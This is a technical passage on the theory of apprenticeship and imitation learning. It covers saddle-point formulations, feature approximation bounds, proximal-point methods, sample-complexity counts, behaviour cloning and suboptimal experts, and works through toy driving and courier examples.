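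The residual is the total amount the two players could gain if each changed its choice while the other's stayed fixed. It is zero at a saddle point. If the algorithm averages its choices over many rounds, the residual of the averages is the sum of the players' regrets divided by the number of rounds.

Suppose the courier always takes the ring road, and the opponent puts equal weight on time and risk. The Lagrangian is $0.3-0.5=-0.2$. The courier cannot do better against these weights, but the opponent could raise the value to −0.1 by putting all the weight on risk. The residual is therefore 0.1, which can be calculated without knowing the best achievable gap. The courier's gap is −0.1 and the best achievable gap is −0.167, so the true excess is 0.067, which is below the residual.

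With approximate constraints, a small residual is not enough by itself. Kamoutsi and colleagues proved that

$$\delta_C(\pi_\theta,\pi_E)\le\alpha^*+\epsilon_{\text{sad}}(\theta,\omega,w)+\epsilon_{\text{approx}},$$

$$\epsilon_{\text{approx}}\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\beta\min_{\theta'}\|\mu_{\theta'}-\mu_{\pi_A}\|_1+\min_{\omega'}\|u_{\omega'}-V_\theta\|_\infty\Big).$$

Here $\pi_A$ is an apprentice policy, and $V_\theta$ is the value function of the extracted policy under its worst basis cost. The first norm sums absolute differences, and the second takes the largest one.

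The proof uses the fact that if the opponent chooses $V_\theta$ as the multiplier, the penalty for flow violations equals the policy's real cost minus its calculated cost. In the toy example, the calculated off-road cost is 0.01. The value function of the policy that never steers back is 1 on the grass and 0.083 on the road, so the penalty is $0.008\times(1-0.083)/0.1=0.073$. Adding it to 0.01 gives the real cost of 0.083. An opponent that can choose this multiplier will therefore penalize a policy whose calculated cost is low only because its approximation violates the flow constraints. The approximation error accounts for cases where the features cannot represent this multiplier or the apprentice's occupancy measure.

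The bound requires very accurate features. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\beta=2$, keeping each part of the approximation error below 0.1 requires approximating the value function to within 0.005 in every state and the occupancy measure to within 0.0025 in total. With $\gamma=0.99$, both tolerances are ten times smaller. The value function requirement is harder to meet because nobody knows in advance which policy the algorithm will extract. A designer who wants a guarantee beforehand needs features that can represent the value functions of many policies, including bad ones.

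### The coherence assumption

Kamoutsi and colleagues weakened this requirement with an assumption about how the two sets of features fit together. For every permitted $\theta$ and every function $u$ with values between −2 and 2, there must be some permitted $\omega$ with

$$\sum_sf_\theta(s)\big(u(s)-u_\omega(s)\big)=0.$$

The compact multipliers can then impose the same total penalty as any unrestricted multiplier in that range. Without this condition, violations in different states might cancel in every sum that the value features can form. The opponent could not penalize these violations, so the residual would be small even if the policy was bad.

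Under this assumption, the learner's excess cost over the expert, under the true cost, is at most

$$\alpha^*+3\,\epsilon_{\text{sad}}+\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\beta\min_{\theta'}\|\mu_{\theta'}-\mu_{\pi_A}\|_1+2\,\|V^*_w-u_{\omega^*}\|_\infty\Big).$$

$V^*_w$ is the optimal value function for weights $w$ that solve the exact dual, and $u_{\omega^*}$ is the best multiplier in the reduced problem. The features now have to represent one optimal value function well, instead of the value function of whatever policy the algorithm extracts.

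The factor of three comes from two inequalities. Leaving aside approximation error, the excess cost above $\alpha^*$ is at most the residual plus twice $F(\theta)/(1-\gamma)$. Coherence then implies that $F(\theta)/(1-\gamma)$ is at most the residual, because otherwise the opponent could gain more than the residual by penalizing the violations. One copy of $F(\theta)/(1-\gamma)$ accounts for the difference between the calculated cost and the policy's real cost. The other comes from removing the Lagrangian's penalty term, and it can be avoided. The proof may use any multiplier of moderate size at that step, and choosing zero makes the penalty term vanish, so the same argument gives a factor of two.

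It is hard to know whether a given set of features is coherent. According to Kamoutsi and colleagues, the coherence assumption holds if the rows of the matrix of value features are orthonormal, that is, of length one and at right angles to each other. But the matrix has one row per state, so orthonormal rows require at least as many features as states, and the approximation is then no longer compact. Fewer features can be enough if they match the violations that the occupancy features can produce.

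Kamoutsi and colleagues also suggest using the optimal value functions of the basis costs as value features, which they say can represent the required value function exactly. This is true if one basis cost alone solves the dual, but not in general. In the toy car, the optimal value for slow driving is zero in both states, because the driver can always go fast. For off-road driving, it is zero on the road and 0.1 on the grass. No combination of these gives the required 0.076 on the road and 0.161 on the grass.

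Their suggestion for the occupancy features is more practical. A designer can use the occupancy measures of existing policies, such as simple heuristics or cheaper, less skilled experts who can provide many recordings. Any mixture of true occupancy measures is also an occupancy measure, so the flow violation is zero and coherence holds automatically. The learner can then only combine the given policies, and the remaining approximation error depends on how closely a combination can match the apprentice.

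### Mirror descent with a simulator

The algorithm finds the approximate saddle point by mirror descent, using a simulator that can sample a next state for any state and action it chooses. It multiplies each $\theta_j$ and each cost weight by an exponential factor, as in multiplicative weights, and updates $\omega$ with a gradient step.

The estimate for $\omega$ shows why a table of transition probabilities is no longer necessary. The program picks a feature $\phi_j$ with probability $\theta_j$, draws a state-action pair $(s,a)$ from it, asks the simulator for a next state $s'$, and draws a starting state $s_0$. The vector

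$$\psi(s_0)-\frac{\psi(s)-\gamma\,\psi(s')}{1-\gamma}$$

is then an unbiased estimate of the gradient. The penalty method needed the sign of each violation, whereas here the violation enters the Lagrangian linearly, so averaging over samples is enough. Each round requires only two next states and one starting state from the simulator.

For a small target $\varepsilon$, the number of rounds is proportional to

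$$\frac{\beta^2m}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

This expression does not depend on the number of states or actions. With 100 occupancy features, $\beta=2$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, it is four million, leaving out constants and logarithms. A larger $\beta$ lets the features represent more value functions but slows learning. The program adds a constant to the Lagrangian that changes neither player's best choice but keeps the gradient estimates for $\theta$ from being negative. This allows a tighter analysis of their noise, which improves the dependence on $m$.

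More rounds reduce the residual but not the approximation error, so an algorithm with poor features converges to a policy that may be worse than the expert's.

Kamoutsi and colleagues tested their formulation on a 16 by 16 grid with four actions. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three with probability 0.1. They drew five basis costs at random, made the expert optimal for one of them and recorded trajectories of 200 steps. Over 20 runs for each number of trajectories, the learned policy came close to the expert even with a modest number. These tests stored the full occupancy measure and value function without using features, so they do not show how large the approximation error is in practice, which is the main uncertainty in the theory.

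### Proximal-point methods

Viano, Kamoutsi and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Point Imitation Learning*, removed both the coherence assumption and the need for a simulator. In their place, they assume a linear Markov decision process, in which the basis costs also describe the transitions:

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^kc_i(s,a)\,P_i(s').$$

Each $P_i$ is an unknown distribution over next states. The basis costs are non-negative and sum to one at every state-action pair, so each pair's transition distribution is a mixture of the $k$ distributions $P_i$.

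This assumption removes the difficulty with value functions. With cost weights $w$, a policy's expected total cost after taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^kc_i(s,a)\Big(w_i+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_i(s')V^\pi(s')\Big),$$

which is a weighted sum of the basis costs for every policy, good or bad. The program can therefore represent $Q^\pi$ exactly with $k$ numbers and never needs a compact occupancy measure. But the same functions have to account for both costs and transitions. Going slowly and steering back both put the toy car on the road, for example, yet they have different costs, so a single feature cannot cover both.

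The algorithm uses the proximal-point method, which in each round looks for the policy that minimises the worst-case gap plus a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. Mirror descent would instead fix the cost that was worst for the previous policy and update the policy to reduce that cost. The two methods coincide in an ordinary decision process, because the cost never changes. In apprenticeship learning the worst cost changes with the policy, and the proximal-point method accounts for that change when choosing the next policy.

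Suppose the courier starts with equal probabilities for the three routes, uses the one-sided class and takes proximal steps of size 5. The gaps after the first four steps are −0.111, −0.147, −0.162 and −0.166, and the optimum is −0.167. These are the gaps of the latest policy, whereas multiplicative weights needed averaging and had reached only −0.144 after 100 rounds.

Each proximal step is harder to compute, since the program must find the cost and the new policy together. Viano and colleagues showed that this amounts to maximising one smooth concave function of the cost weights $w$ and the weights $q$ that define $Q=\sum_iq_ic_i$:

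$$-\frac1\eta\log\sum_ix_i\,e^{-\eta e_i}+(1-\gamma)\langle\nu_0,V_q\rangle-\sum_iw_i\,\hat\rho_{c_i}(\pi_E),$$

$$e_i=w_i+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_i(s')V_q(s')-q_i.$$

Here $x_i$ is the previous policy's expected basis cost and $V_q$ is a smoothed minimum of $Q$ over actions. The last two terms are the objective of the dual linear program, which is the lowest achievable cost minus the expert's cost. The dual also requires non-negative slack everywhere, which the logarithm softens into a penalty on negative values of $e_i$. The algorithm computes the new policy by multiplying each action's previous probability by $e^{-\alpha Q(s,a)}$ and rescaling. It estimates the gradients from transitions it collects by running its current policy, so it doesn't have to start a simulator in arbitrary states.

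If the program solves every step exactly, the worst-case gap of the mixture of $K$ policies is at most

$$\frac1K\Big(\frac{\log k}{\eta}+\frac{\log|A|}{\alpha}\Big)$$

plus the error from finite demonstrations, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With $\eta=\alpha=1$, 64 basis costs and four actions, 56 rounds bring the first part below 0.1. The bound for multiplicative weights required about 3,300 rounds, although each of those rounds solved a different problem.

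Inexact steps weaken the guarantee considerably. An error of $\epsilon_t$ in the concave objective of round $t$ adds $C\sqrt{\epsilon_t}+\epsilon_t$ to that round's share of the bound. Viano and colleagues assume that every policy the algorithm produces visits all combinations of features often enough to keep the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of average products $c_ic_j$ above some positive number. This number measures exploration, and $C$ is inversely proportional to it. If it is 0.01 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, $C$ is about 1,700, and each objective must be accurate to within about $3\times10^{-9}$ to keep the added error below 0.1.

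This assumption can conflict with learning a good policy. If the courier's features identify the three routes, the smallest eigenvalue is the share of the least-used route. The motorway's share is 0.3% after four steps and keeps shrinking, because the apprentice should not use it at all. A similar problem limits the claim that the error analysis extends to neural networks. Viano and colleagues extend it by giving each state-action pair its own feature, which makes the linear assumption trivially true. But the smallest eigenvalue is then at most one divided by the number of pairs, so $C$ again grows with the size of the problem.

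Learning without a simulator also takes more samples overall. To reach a gap of order $\varepsilon$, the method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^5$ sampled transitions, so halving $\varepsilon$ requires 32 times as many. With the 2021 method, halving $\varepsilon$ requires four times as many, provided that its features are good enough.

The method performed better in experiments than these constants would lead one to expect. In small environments where it could be run exactly as in the theory, it outperformed GAIL and IQ-Learn. With neural networks, it did well on two classic control tasks, balancing a pole and swinging up a two-link arm, though not as well as IQ-Learn. It also matched the expert on four simulated robots. Because the robots' actions are continuous, the policy update could not be computed exactly and was approximated with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

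A variant uses the expert's behaviour as the reference point for the penalty and needs no interaction with the environment. It was competitive with IQ-Learn and reached the expert's level in the video game Pong after about 200,000 recorded state-action pairs.

Because the method produces an explicit cost function, Viano and colleagues could also test whether that cost remained useful in a different environment. They swapped the effects of the actions on a grid so that, for example, "down" moved the agent left. The imitating policy and the original expert's policy both failed in the changed grid, but a new policy optimised for the recovered cost was optimal for the true cost. They do not expect recovered costs to transfer this way in general, because different costs can explain the same behaviour.

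SPOIL, a 2025 method from Moulin and colleagues, relaxes the assumption about the environment further. It requires the candidate functions to include every policy's $Q^\pi$. This condition always holds in a linear Markov decision process when the cost is a weighted sum of the basis costs, but it can also hold when the transitions are not linear. SPOIL uses only recordings, so it does not need to explore.

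## How many demonstrations and how much interaction the guarantee needs

Every guarantee so far compares the learner with the expert's true expected costs, but in practice the learner has only estimates from recordings. Because the cost is a weighted sum of basis costs, the linear program uses only the expert's $k$ expected basis costs, and the number of recordings needed to estimate them does not depend on the number of states.

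The recordings do not have to include the expert's actions, as long as the basis costs do not depend on them. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) gives the example of a driving video that shows how the car moves but not what the driver does. Behaviour cloning learns by copying actions, so it cannot use such a video.

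### Counting recordings

One complete recording provides one estimate of each expected basis cost:

$$X_i=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t).$$

If the basis costs lie between −1 and 1, so does $X_i$, and its expected value is $\rho_{c_i}(\pi_E)$. The steps within a recording depend on one another, but separate recordings are independent, which is all that Hoeffding's inequality requires. For the average $\bar X_i$ of $N$ recordings, it gives

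$$\Pr\big(|\bar X_i-\rho_{c_i}(\pi_E)|>\varepsilon\big)\le2e^{-N\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

The probability that at least one of the $k$ estimates is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $k$ times as large. Setting this equal to a permitted failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $N$ gives

$$N=\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

With $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$, the learner needs about 4,800 recordings for 10 basis costs and 8,500 for 1,000. If the solver is exact, the apprentice's gap is then within $2\varepsilon=0.1$ of the best achievable gap. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the number of recordings, while this hundredfold increase in basis costs less than doubles it.

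The 2021 theorem of Kamoutsi and colleagues requires $8\log(4k/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ recordings. This is the same formula with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both halved, which leaves room for other errors, such as noise from the simulator. For 10 basis costs, this is about 21,400 recordings.

Real recordings also end. If a recording covers steps 0 to $H$, the missing steps have a total weight of

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=H+1}^{\infty}\gamma^t=\gamma^{H+1},$$

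so stopping early changes each average by at most $\gamma^{H+1}$. To keep this error below 0.005, a recording needs 51 steps when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 528 when it is 0.99. The 4,800 recordings then contain about 245,000 steps in one case and 2.5 million in the other. Abbeel and Ng's two-minute drive had 1,200 steps, barely enough for two of the longer recordings.

Random stopping avoids the truncation error. Suppose the recorder stops with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step and keeps only the last state-action pair. That pair is an exact draw from the expert's occupancy measure, the kind of data Moulin and colleagues assume. Its basis costs lie between −1 and 1, so the same $N$ is enough. The average recording has only $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, but all except the last are discarded.

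Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of recordings that is enough for any expert, but many experts need far fewer. The courier from the earlier example tosses a coin before every delivery. With two basis costs, the formula gives about 3,500 recordings. But when $\gamma$ is 0.9, the courier's average time in a single recording has a standard deviation of only 0.115, because the coin tosses largely average out. About 20 recordings are enough to estimate both costs to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If the courier tossed the coin once and then kept to the same route, the expected costs would be the same, but the standard deviation would be 0.5 and the learner would need about 380 recordings.

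### Why weights between −1 and 1 need more

In the convex class, only the largest estimation error matters, but in the box class the errors add up. If each of the $k$ averages is off by $\varepsilon$, the gap can be off by $k\varepsilon$. To keep the total error below $\varepsilon$, each average must be accurate to within $\varepsilon/k$, which takes $k^2$ times as many recordings. With the same settings as before, this means 480,000 recordings for 10 basis costs and 8.5 billion for 1,000.

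Part of this increase comes from scale. If the basis costs overlap, a cost in the box can be $k$ times as large as any single basis cost, so an error of 0.05 is small by comparison. Dividing all the weights by $k$ brings the costs back between −1 and 1, and the original count is again enough for an error of 0.05 on the new scale.

If the basis costs are shares of separate regions, as on Abbeel and Ng's grid, the costs in the box already lie between −1 and 1. But the errors cannot all be large, because the shares in each recording sum to at most one. Let $v_i$ be the variance of $X_i$. The expected error of the $i$-th average is at most $\sqrt{v_i/N}$, and the variances sum to at most one, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

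$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^k\big|\bar X_i-\rho_{c_i}(\pi_E)\big|\le\sum_{i=1}^k\sqrt{\frac{v_i}{N}}\le\sqrt{\frac kN}.$$

Reaching an expected total error of 0.05 then takes at most 4,000 recordings for 10 regions and 400,000 for 1,000. This bound grows in proportion to the number of regions, $k$, rather than $k^2$.

The 2022 theorem by Kamoutsi and colleagues uses the box class and asks for at least

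$$\frac{32k^2\log(4k/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon^2}$$

recordings. The power of $1-\gamma$ in this formula is too low. The theorem uses unnormalised costs, so the sum for one recording can be anywhere between $-1/(1-\gamma)$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality with accuracy $\varepsilon/(4k)$ and failure probability $\delta/(2k)$ for each basis cost. This requires

$$N\ge\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\frac{4k}{\varepsilon}\Big)^2\log\frac{4k}{\delta}=\frac{32k^2\log(4k/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

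With $\gamma=0.99$, the correct count is a hundred times the published one. (A line in the proof also has $k$ where $k^2$ belongs, and an extra 2 in the denominator.)

Even a sharper proof could not justify the smaller, published number of recordings. Suppose there is one basis cost, and the expert tosses a coin at the start and then incurs a cost of either 1 or −1 at every step, depending on the result. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.05$, the published number of recordings gives an estimate with a standard error of $0.84\,\varepsilon$, but the proof requires the error to stay below $\varepsilon/4$. The correction changes only the number of recordings in the theorem. In normalised units, the permitted error is $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$, and the corrected formula written in terms of it does not contain the discount factor.

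### What the learner has to sample for itself

The learner also has to work out the cost of its own policies. It can calculate this from a table of transition probabilities if it has one, and otherwise it has to sample the environment. The recordings are a poor substitute for sampling because they contain only the actions that the expert took. If the toy expert always drives slowly, for example, the recordings don't show how often a fast car leaves the road.

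A simulator is the most convenient source of samples, since the learner can ask about any state and action. Even so, the number of samples can be large. Moulin and colleagues cite a lower bound for ordinary reinforcement learning with a simulator, which in normalised units is on the order of

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon^2}$$

samples for $S$ states and $A$ actions. With a single basis cost, the apprentice's problem is ordinary reinforcement learning, so the same bound applies to any method that must always come within $\varepsilon$ of $\alpha^*$. Kamoutsi and colleagues' 2021 algorithm avoids the dependence on $S$ only by describing the occupancy measure with a few features, at the price of an approximation error.

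Without a simulator, the learner has to run whole episodes and can study a state only by reaching it. Whether it must explore deliberately depends on how many recordings it has. Shani and colleagues discuss a 2005 result by Abbeel and Ng for a slightly different setting, where the learner observes the true costs. In that setting, exploration is unnecessary with on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ recordings, because the learner can then estimate the transitions accurately wherever the expert goes. However, the method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^5$ interactions with the environment.

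Online Apprenticeship Learning, which does explore, works with any number of recordings. Under its bound on the gap per step, the number of episodes needed grows only as $1/\varepsilon^2$ but is still large. For the chain with two states, two actions and 32 steps, reducing the interaction term to 0.1 takes about 820,000 episodes, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Reducing the recordings term to 0.1 takes 12,800 recordings. Shani and colleagues ran their experiments on this chain for only 10,000 episodes, so their results do not depend on the bound being tight.

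Both terms grow with the number of states, so they are of little use in large problems. Moulin and colleagues replaced the states with $d$ features in a linear Markov decision process. The proximal-point method from the previous section makes a similar assumption, but also assumes that every policy it produces explores well. The newer algorithm instead adds incentives to explore in two ways.

Like Online Apprenticeship Learning, the algorithm gives unfamiliar state-action pairs a bonus. In a linear model, this bonus can be very large for a rarely tried pair, and repeated updates could make the value estimates grow without limit. The algorithm therefore also assumes that an uncertain action may lead to "heaven", an imaginary state with the best possible reward forever. The more uncertain the pair, the higher the assumed probability of this transition. Because heaven's value has a fixed limit,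 the estimates stay bounded while still favoring uncertain pairs.

In normalised units, and without logarithmic factors, their theorem requires

$$K\approx\frac{d^3}{(1-\gamma)^{5/2}\varepsilon^2}\ \text{episodes}\qquad\text{and}\qquad N\approx\frac{W^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{expert samples},$$

where $W$ is the largest permitted length of the cost's weight vector. Moulin and colleagues describe this as the first bound for learning from features alone in which both numbers grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$. The proximal-point method needed on the order of $1/\varepsilon^5$ transitions.

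They also proved that some problems require on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ interactions even with unlimited expert data. The upper bound's dependence on $\varepsilon$ is therefore the best possible, but the two bounds differ widely in their other factors. For 20 features, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the upper bound is about 250 million episodes and the lower bound is about 2,000 interactions, again ignoring constants.

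### The classical case against behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning needs no interaction, so it is the natural baseline. Its theory mostly deals with tasks of fixed length $H$ and undiscounted total cost. Dividing that total by $H$ gives a cost per step, which corresponds to the normalised cost used here. A total excess cost that grows as $H^2$ is therefore an excess per step that grows as $H$.

The classical argument assumes that the clone makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each step and never recovers. It makes its first mistake at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ and then pays the full cost for the remaining $H-t+1$ steps. The expected total is

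$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}(H-t+1)\,\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}\le\min\{H,\ \epsilon H^2\}.$$

A clone that makes a mistake on one step in a thousand loses about 5% of the steps in a 100-step task and 37% in a 1,000-step task.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, asked whether this growth comes from behaviour cloning or from the problem itself. Their learner has a separate rule for each step, so seeing the expert's action in a state at step 5 doesn't help it choose an action in the same state at step 6. If the expert visits a state with probability $p$ at some step, the state is missing from all $N$ recordings of that step with probability $(1-p)^N$. Since $p(1-p)^N$ is at most $1/(eN)$, summing over the $S$ states bounds the probability that the expert is in an unrecorded state by $S/(eN)$ at each step. Inserting this error rate into the classical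 argument gives an excess per step on the order of $SH/N$ for a deterministic expert.

They then proved that no method can do better in the worst case, even one that acts in the environment for $N$ episodes and asks the expert what to do along the way. In a state it has never visited, the learner doesn't know what the expert would do or where its own actions lead. This lower bound is stronger than an older one by Ross and Bagnell, which applies only to a particular learner. On their example, behaviour cloning makes no errors after a single recording.

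Knowing the transition probabilities changes the result, because the learner can plan a way back to the expert's path. Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm MIMIC-MD copies the expert in every recorded state and, elsewhere, chooses actions that make its overall visits match the recordings as closely as possible. The table gives the excess per step for a deterministic expert and the number of recordings needed to reduce it to 0.05 with 100 states, leaving out constants.

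| Method or limit | Excess per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | $SH/N$ | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| MIMIC-MD, known transitions | $\min\{\sqrt{S/N},\ S\sqrt H/N\}$ | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Lower bound, known transitions | $S/N$ | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The rate $\sqrt{S/N}$ is the rate above for separate regions, with one region for each state. Matching the expert's occupancy measure can therefore remove the dependence on task length, but the number of recordings needed then grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$.

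### Whole recordings instead of single steps

Most practical policies do not have a separate rule for every step. A neural network uses the same parameters at every step, and Foster and colleagues showed that sharing parameters in this way removes the extra factor of $H$.

The idea is easiest to see when the expert and all candidate policies are deterministic. Let $\Pi$ be a finite set of policies that contains the expert's. Consider a candidate that would disagree with the expert somewhere in a fraction $q$ of all recordings. It fits all $N$ recordings with probability $(1-q)^N\le e^{-qN}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate that fits all the recordings therefore has

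$$q\le\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

The learner and the expert take the same actions until they first disagree, so up to that point they reach the same states with the same probabilities. The learner therefore disagrees with the expert in only a fraction $q$ of its own episodes. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the learner's average cost per step exceeds the expert's by at most $q$, however long the task is.

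This is consistent with the classical argument. A clone that errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step may err at least once in a fraction $H\epsilon$ of its episodes. But a longer recording also provides more chances to detect a wrong policy. The classical analysis includes the damage from a long task but leaves out this benefit.

Foster and colleagues' theorem for cloning with the logarithmic loss has a constant of 8 and covers randomised candidate policies. Under the simple bound above, about 2,800 recordings are enough to keep the excess at 0.05 with probability 0.95 when there are 100 states, four actions and the same rule at every step. If each of 1,000 steps has its own rule, $\log|\Pi|$ is a thousand times as large and the count rises to 2.8 million, in line with Rajaraman and colleagues' result.

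On a grid with 65,536 cells and four actions, the bound for cloning an arbitrary deterministic expert to within an excess of 0.05 is 1.8 million recordings. Apprenticeship learning with 64 basis costs needs about 25,000 for the same excess, since each average must be accurate to within 0.025. It needs fewer because it estimates only 64 averages, while cloning has to learn an action for every cell. Cloning needs fewer recordings when the policy is simple or the permitted excess is small enough. Halving the permitted excess doubles the recordings needed to clone a deterministic expert but quadruples the number needed to estimate the averages.

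An expert who randomises is harder to clone. The bound on the excess per step then contains the term

$$\frac1H\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices affect the total cost. This variance is at most $H^2$, so in the worst case the number of recordings grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, just as it does for estimating averages. The two couriers show the range. For the one who tosses a coin before each delivery, $\sigma^2$ is $H/4$ for either basis cost, so longer recordings help. For the one who tosses it only once, $\sigma^2$ is $H^2/4$ and they do not. Foster and colleagues proved that the dependence on $\sigma^2$ is unavoidable, even for a learner that can question the expert.

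Foster and colleagues also tested how task length affects cloning. In a simulated walking task and the Atari game BeamRider, longer episodes did not significantly increase the clone's shortfall, measured as a fraction of the expert's score. The shortfall grew in a task that required closing a sequence of brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the expert network, which has to be more complicated when the sequences are longer. In every test the clone had the same network architecture as the expert, so it could represent the expert's policy, which is not guaranteed when the expert is a human driver.

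If no candidate policy matches the expert, the factor of $H$ can return. When even the best candidate errs on a fraction $\epsilon$ of the expert's steps, cloning that minimises the number of mistakes can have an excess per step on the order of $H\epsilon$, and more recordings do not help. SPOIL, the offline method by Moulin and colleagues, does not need the candidates to include the expert's policy, because it makes an assumption about the learner's value functions instead.

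### When interaction helps

Interaction can mean practising in the environment or asking the expert for more advice, and these help under different assumptions. Foster and colleagues proved that neither improves in general on cloning with the logarithmic loss if the learner can represent the expert and shares parameters across steps. Their counterexample has two states, two actions and two candidate policies. For a deterministic expert, the excess per step is still on the order of $1/N$, even when the learner knows the transitions and can question the expert, and mistakes are easy to correct.

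Practice helps when the recordings don't settle many of the learner's decisions but interacting with the environment can. In Rajaraman and colleagues' setting, for example, knowing the transitions lets the learner return to familiar states. Practice also helps when the policy class is huge and the cost class is small, as on the grid. If the recordings lack actions, practice is the only way to find out which actions produce the recorded behaviour. In Shani and colleagues' experiment with 50 starting states, practice improved on cloning only while the recordings missed many of those states.

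Advice from the expert helps when mistakes are easy to correct and each step has its own rule. Foster and colleagues measure how hard mistakes are to correct by $\mu$, the largest extra cost of a single wrong action if the expert takes over afterwards. For a deterministic expert, asking for advice in the states the learner reaches reduces the bound on the excess cost per step from about $\log|\Pi|/N$ to $\mu\log|\Pi|/(HN)$. If a mistake adds no more than the cost of a single step, this removes the factor of $H$ that $\log|\Pi|$ contains when each step has its own rule. If a mistake can ruin the rest of the task, $\mu$ can be as large as $H$, so the advantage disappears.

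Advice can also spare the learner from copying a complicated part of the expert's behavior. In one of Foster and colleagues' constructions, the expert's first action follows an intricate random rule, but a simple second action can correct any bad start. A learner that has only recordings and must choose from the given policy class has to learn that rule, while one that can ask for advice only has to learn the correction. The number of episodes the second learner needs does not depend on how intricate the rule is.

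In another construction, the expert never visits a certain state, but the action it would take there shows which of two policies it follows. A learner that goes there on purpose and asks the expert what to do can identify the policy after a few episodes. DAgger, the standard method for asking an expert about the states a learner reaches, gives no benefit here because it doesn't steer the learner toward informative states. Foster and colleagues call these examples somewhat contrived and leave open how often real tasks have this structure.

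## Experts who are not optimal

An apprentice can learn everything a recording has to teach and still drive badly, because the recording may show a bad driver. The learner's distance from the best possible policy has two parts:

$$\rho_{c_{\text{true}}}(\pi)-\min_{\pi'}\rho_{c_{\text{true}}}(\pi')=\big(\rho_{c_{\text{true}}}(\pi)-\rho_{c_{\text{true}}}(\pi_E)\big)+\big(\rho_{c_{\text{true}}}(\pi_E)-\min_{\pi'}\rho_{c_{\text{true}}}(\pi')\big).$$

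The first bracket compares the learner with the expert. The worst-case gap bounds this bracket however poor the expert is, because the proof only requires the true cost to be in the class. The second bracket is the expert's shortfall, which the learner's constraints do not limit. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls an expert suboptimal if its policy does not earn the highest possible reward, which means the second bracket is positive.

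Anna, from the coin-toss example, goes fast on half of her road steps and never steers back off the grass. Her slow share is 0.345 and her off-road share is 0.310. If the true cost weighs the two equally, her cost is 0.328, while the optimal driver, who always goes fast and always steers back, has a cost of 0.041. In the Euclidean ball or the box, a learner with a gap of zero matches both of Anna's shares, so its cost is also 0.328, about eight times the optimum.

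A one-sided class helps because Anna is suboptimal under every cost in it. Her apprentice goes fast on 88% of road steps and always steers back, which gives a gap of −0.237. Its cost under equal weights is 0.091, far below Anna's but more than twice the optimum.

Anna's recordings can even make the learner's worst case worse. In Syed and Schapire's version without an expert, the learner minimises its largest basis cost instead of its largest excess over the expert. For the toy car, this brings the slow share and the off-road share to 0.076 each, so the cost is at most 0.076 under any weights. Anna's apprentice has a slow share of 0.108, so its cost would be 0.108 if only slow driving mattered. Anna drives slowly so often that the apprentice can also drive slowly quite often and still beat her by a wide margin.

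Guaranteeing how close the learner is to the optimum requires outside information about the expert. If the expert is known to be within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, then the learner is within $\delta_C(\pi,\pi_E)+\varepsilon$ of it.

### The 2008 driving experiment

Syed and colleagues compared multiplicative weights with the linear program on a simulated busy three-lane highway, where the car could move left or right and speed up or slow down. At each step the car earned 1/2 for avoiding a collision, 1/2 for staying on the road, and 1/2, 3/4 or 1 for speed. With $\gamma=0.9$, the highest possible totals were 5, 5 and 10.

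The table describes the three experts, each optimal for one basis reward, and gives the average scores over the 10,000 random weightings. The scores are unnormalised sums, and higher is better.

| Expert | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second | Expert's score | Multiplicative weights | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fast" | Fast | 1.1 | 10 | 8.25 | 9.83 | 8.84 |
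| "Avoid" | Slow | 0 | 10 | 6.32 | 8.76 | 7.26 |
| "Road" | Slow | 1.1 | 0 | 7.49 | 9.74 | 8.12 |

Both learners also equalled each expert on its own speciality, where no improvement was possible.

The random weights probably did not sum to one. If they had, each would have averaged 1/3, and no policy could have scored more than 6.7 on average. Independent weights between 0 and 1 would average 1/2 and allow average scores of up to 10, which fits the scores. On that assumption, multiplicative weights achieved about 90% of the possible improvement over the "fast" and "road" experts and 66% over the "avoid" expert. The linear program achieved between 25% and 34%. The true percentages may be higher, because heavy traffic may make it impossible to score 10.

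Since the two methods have the same theoretical guarantee, Syed and colleagues suspect that a stronger guarantee might hold for multiplicative weights. They recommend multiplicative weights when the expert may be far from optimal, and the linear program when speed matters more. They also suggest that methods for computing robust strategies in games might improve the linear program.

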